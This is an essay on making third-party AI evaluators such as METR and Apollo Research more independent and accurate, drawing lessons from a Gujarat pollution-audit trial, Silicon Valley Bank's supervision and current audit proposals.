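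The regulator had been using its own information to target factories it expected to be dirty. Half of the factories got less than one inspection a year, while the ones it suspected most could get ten. The study used the experiment and a model of the regulator's choices to estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That ratio depends on the model, unlike the difference in what the inspectors found, which comes directly from the data.

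This is good evidence for letting inspectors follow their suspicions, even where one might expect serious corruption. But the study also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Suppose a developer has done 200 training runs, 10 of which had a serious problem, and an embedded team has time to examine 20. If the team picks them at random, it will find one bad run on average. If conversations with staff point it towards 40 suspicious runs that include 8 of the bad ones, and it examines 20 of those, it will find four on average, but it will never find the two that aren't on the list. A few random checks outside the list probably wouldn't find them either, but over several years they would show whether the staff's tips were missing something important.

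The team can do this only if it has a complete list of the runs. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within one training run, but the two agreed on the run in advance. The largest run is a sensible choice, but it is also probably the one OpenAI's staff have watched most closely. A fairer arrangement would give the evaluators an index of every large run and every reported incident, and let them choose from it without explaining why. The company could still object to particular requests on security grounds, and the evaluators could publish how often it did.

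### Who has to act on what they find?

Banking agencies assign each of the largest American banks a team of examiners who work only on that bank, often for years. The bank must show them its books, and they can demand changes. The agencies also rotate the team leaders, in some cases after about five years. Anthropic and Amodei have cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators, so its failures are relevant here.

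Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. In 2021 the Federal Reserve gave it a dedicated supervisory team, as it does for large banks. Much of the bank's money was in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the authorities closed the bank the next morning.

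The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published seven weeks later, concluded that supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. But they had noticed many problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In several yearly examinations, supervisors had remarked on weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they made no formal finding about them until November 2022. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began to prepare an enforcement action, which they hadn't finished when the bank collapsed.

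Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, partly blamed policies from before he took charge of supervision, a claim his predecessor rejected. Nobody seriously disputes that the supervisors saw important problems and acted too slowly.

Better access would have helped with the first failure, but not much with the second, where the examiners needed deadlines that triggered escalation automatically. For example, a serious finding that a company hadn't fixed within 90 days could go to someone more senior who has never worked with that company. The person who found the problem would then not have to keep choosing between waiting longer and confronting people she sees every day. Such a rule could tempt evaluators to call a serious problem minor, so someone outside the team should occasionally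 check how it classifies its findings.

When evaluators are embedded in an AI company, the obvious person to receive overdue findings is a colleague at their own organisation who doesn't work inside the company. She could also decide what to publish, so that the embedded staff wouldn't have to defend every criticism to the people they work beside. She would know less about the company and might misjudge a finding that the embedded team understood, so the team should be able to answer her before she publishes anything.

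Bank examiners can order a bank to make changes, but they normally keep their ratings secret, so most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers had no idea what the supervisors thought of it. METR, an embedded evaluator, can publish its findings about Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything. Publicity may be enough to make a company fix an embarrassing flaw, but it is much less likely to stop a training run worth billions of dollars. A warning may also come too late if it is published only after months of discussion about what to remove.

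Leicht would give embedded evaluators a direct line to the US government, which could call the company's chief executive if something looked wrong. He also thinks evaluators would be freer to be tough once the government required companies to let them in. He admits a system based on phone calls from the White House isn't ideal, but doubts that Congress will pass a law in time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that includes embedded evaluators.

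The EU's AI Office already has legal powers over models on the EU market, but in November it still had to ask how many incidents there had been. An embedded evaluator could tell the Office which records to request without handing over any secrets. The evaluator's contract would have to permit this, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily has little reason to agree.

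## Does changing who chooses and pays the evaluator make the findings more accurate?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because those companies invited them. In a trial in India, pollution auditors became much more truthful when factories could no longer choose or pay them. This is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays evaluators can make them more truthful. But the trial also relied on other people remeasuring the same pollution, which is hard to copy when judging whether an AI model is safe.

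### How developers choose and pay evaluators now

A frontier developer usually picks its own third-party evaluator, which is a private or non-profit organisation. The two then negotiate what the evaluator may see, how long it has and what it may publish. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, disagree about whether the developer should also pay the evaluator.

METR is funded by donations. It refuses money from AI companies and now also refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier developer. AI companies do give it large amounts of free model use. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

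Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

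An evaluator that refuses a fee may still not control its report. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR had even fewer rights in its earliest work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's tests of GPT-4 and an early Claude model were informal pilots, not audits. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the tests to affect a release.

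Evaluators also keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but means fewer people can spot a mistake.

### Why an unpaid evaluator may still want to please

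Apollo's rule against fees that depend on the result removes the most direct financial incentive to favor a developer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to win another contract. There are only a few frontier developers, so each one is a large part of Apollo's possible business.

METR has no fee to lose, and it could probably replace the free model use. Its $71 million is more than 170 times the cost of the model use in the Hugging Face investigation, though METR also has to pay its staff. But only Anthropic can let METR test an unreleased Anthropic model, so no donor can replace that access.

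Losing access might also make it harder for METR to hire. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs researchers who might otherwise work for a developer, and they probably want to study the newest models.

Even so, METR has published blunt criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. This is not a finding that the risk was high. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic let METR's embedded team in five months later.

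One published criticism can't show how often evaluators soften their wording in private. METR itself says its wish to stay on good terms with developers affected its Hugging Face report. The developers most willing to give METR access may be the ones that mind criticism least.

### When factories could no longer choose their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for its dirtier factories in 1996. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator.

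The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A factory that didn't submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

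Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
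- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

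Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent technicians to some of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories kept particles in their chimney smoke within the legal limit, but the technicians found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

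Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

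Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest auditor. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

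The researchers tested the four parts together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors. The parts probably depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If rechecks were the only change, factories would still hire the auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time.

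### What would carry over to AI?

Many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers, and nothing suggests that METR or Apollo does this. The 80% fall is therefore a poor guide to what a similar reform would achieve in AI. But the Gujarat reform shows that the same people can report differently when someone else hires them, pays them and checks their work.

Rechecking is harder for AI than for waste water. Two teams can run the same test on the same version of a model, using UK AISI's Inspect software for example, just as two technicians can sample the same water with the same equipment. But honest teams may still get different results. Suppose a model breaks into a computer network in 10% of attempts, and two teams each make 20 attempts. Each team has about a 12% chance of seeing no break-ins (0.9²⁰), so one could report that the model never succeeded while the other reports two successes.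 With 100 attempts each, the chance of seeing none is negligible, but the test costs five times as much. Evaluators also need time to repeat a test. SecureBio had eight days with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Some findings are judgements that nobody can check by repeating a measurement. A second reviewer could read Anthropic's February report and decide that it did support its conclusion, and both reviewers could be honest. An accuracy bonus would be a bad idea for these findings, because evaluators would earn it by predicting the second reviewer's opinion.

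Rechecks deter softened reports less when experts often disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose an evaluator works with five developers. It will lose one of them if it reports honestly. If it softens its report, it will lose all five if the softening is exposed and none otherwise. If a recheck always exposes softening, a 20% chance of a recheck is just enough to remove the advantage of softening, because the expected loss is then also one developer (20% × 5 = 1). If a recheck exposes softening only half the time because experts often disagree, the chance of a recheck must be 40%.

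There are also too few AI evaluators for random assignment to work as it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. If only two organisations can examine a developer's training methods, and both hope to work with that developer again, choosing between them at random changes little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in industries where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. METR's repeated visits to OpenAI showed that AI is one of these industries.

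The need to protect secrets is a further obstacle, because a developer would have to show its training methods to an evaluator it hadn't chosen, and perhaps to a second one who rechecks the work. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers could reasonably ask for rechecks to take place in their own offices. They could also have the right to reject, say, one assigned evaluator a year on security grounds, much as lawyers can reject a limited number of jurors.

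Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory after a bad report, which gave the factory a reason to clean up. The EU AI Office has comparable powers over developers, but METR and CAISI don't. More accurate findings might therefore change companies' behavior less in the United States.

### Who would choose and pay under the new plans?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private audits of whole companies, including their security, internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

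At level 1, which the paper describes as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

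These levels are useful because "independently audited" can mean many different things. But they mainly describe how well an auditor can detect a company's dishonesty, and they offer less protection against an auditor who is too lenient. To guard against leniency, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit that oversees auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that would probably get more work from the plan, although, according to the paper, their employers don't necessarily endorse it.

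The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This plan is the closest to the Gujarat trial.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
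| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Technicians, who remeasured 20% of readings |
| Apollo now | The developer | Usually the developer | No official body |
| METR now | The developer | Donors | No official body |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | The developer, with limits on shopping around | Still open | A new "auditor of auditors" |
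| Federation of American Scientists' plan | The clearinghouse | The industry, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse and the government |

The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that companies could choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad audit has good reason to stay out. The clearinghouse might also start to please its largest members. If one developer supplied a quarter of the fees and threatened to leave, the managers would be tempted to go easy on it, as auditors are when the companies they audit pay them directly. The Gujarat trial can't show how likely this is, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves. One remedy would be to make membership a condition of selling AI to the government. Brundage and colleagues already want audits to be part of government purchasing.

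Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. This stops companies from skipping an audit in a bad year, but Gujarat's old system was also compulsory and annual. If developers in Illinois hire their own auditors and nobody repeats part of the work to check it, the reports could arrive on time but be too generous.

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct. This would help companies avoid auditors with a bad record. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official certificates, and many filed false readings anyway. A register is more useful if someone regularly checks the auditors' work, because few outsiders will know enough about an audit to complain.

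The voluntary White House accord relies most on the companies, since each of the six signatories will choose and pay its own outside auditor. They also plan board-level reviews. A company's directors should see the auditor's findings, but other people should too, because directors are also responsible for the company's success.

Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the board and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a version with confidential details removed. The auditor should write that summary, because one written by the company can mislead the public even if the audit was honest.

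### Private auditors or government testers?

Private evaluators can often raise money and publish faster than governments. METR has $71 million in commitments, about seven times the American testing centre's regular yearly budget, although it may spend the money over several years. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, while the White House was still stopping the government's testers from publishing most of their verdicts.

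Governments have some expertise that private evaluators lack, especially on weapons and foreign hackers, because much of that knowledge is classified. They can also keep testing when a developer is annoyed with them, if the law gives them access. UK AISI has no legal right to access, so in this respect it is hardly more independent of developers than METR is.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently of the president. But the clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body. A president who can direct an agency's tests could presumably also press the clearinghouse to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Assigning auditors by a public random draw would make this harder, at least once there are enough auditors.

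Private evaluators aren't entirely separate from governments either. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office. These payments make METR less dependent on developers, but they also make UK AISI less suitable for rechecking METR's work.

European law already lets the Commission combine public authority with private expertise by appointing independent experts whom the developer doesn't choose. For the most important models, the Commission could appoint two teams and ask a third to repeat a sample of their tests. It would then need three qualified teams that weren't already working for the developer.
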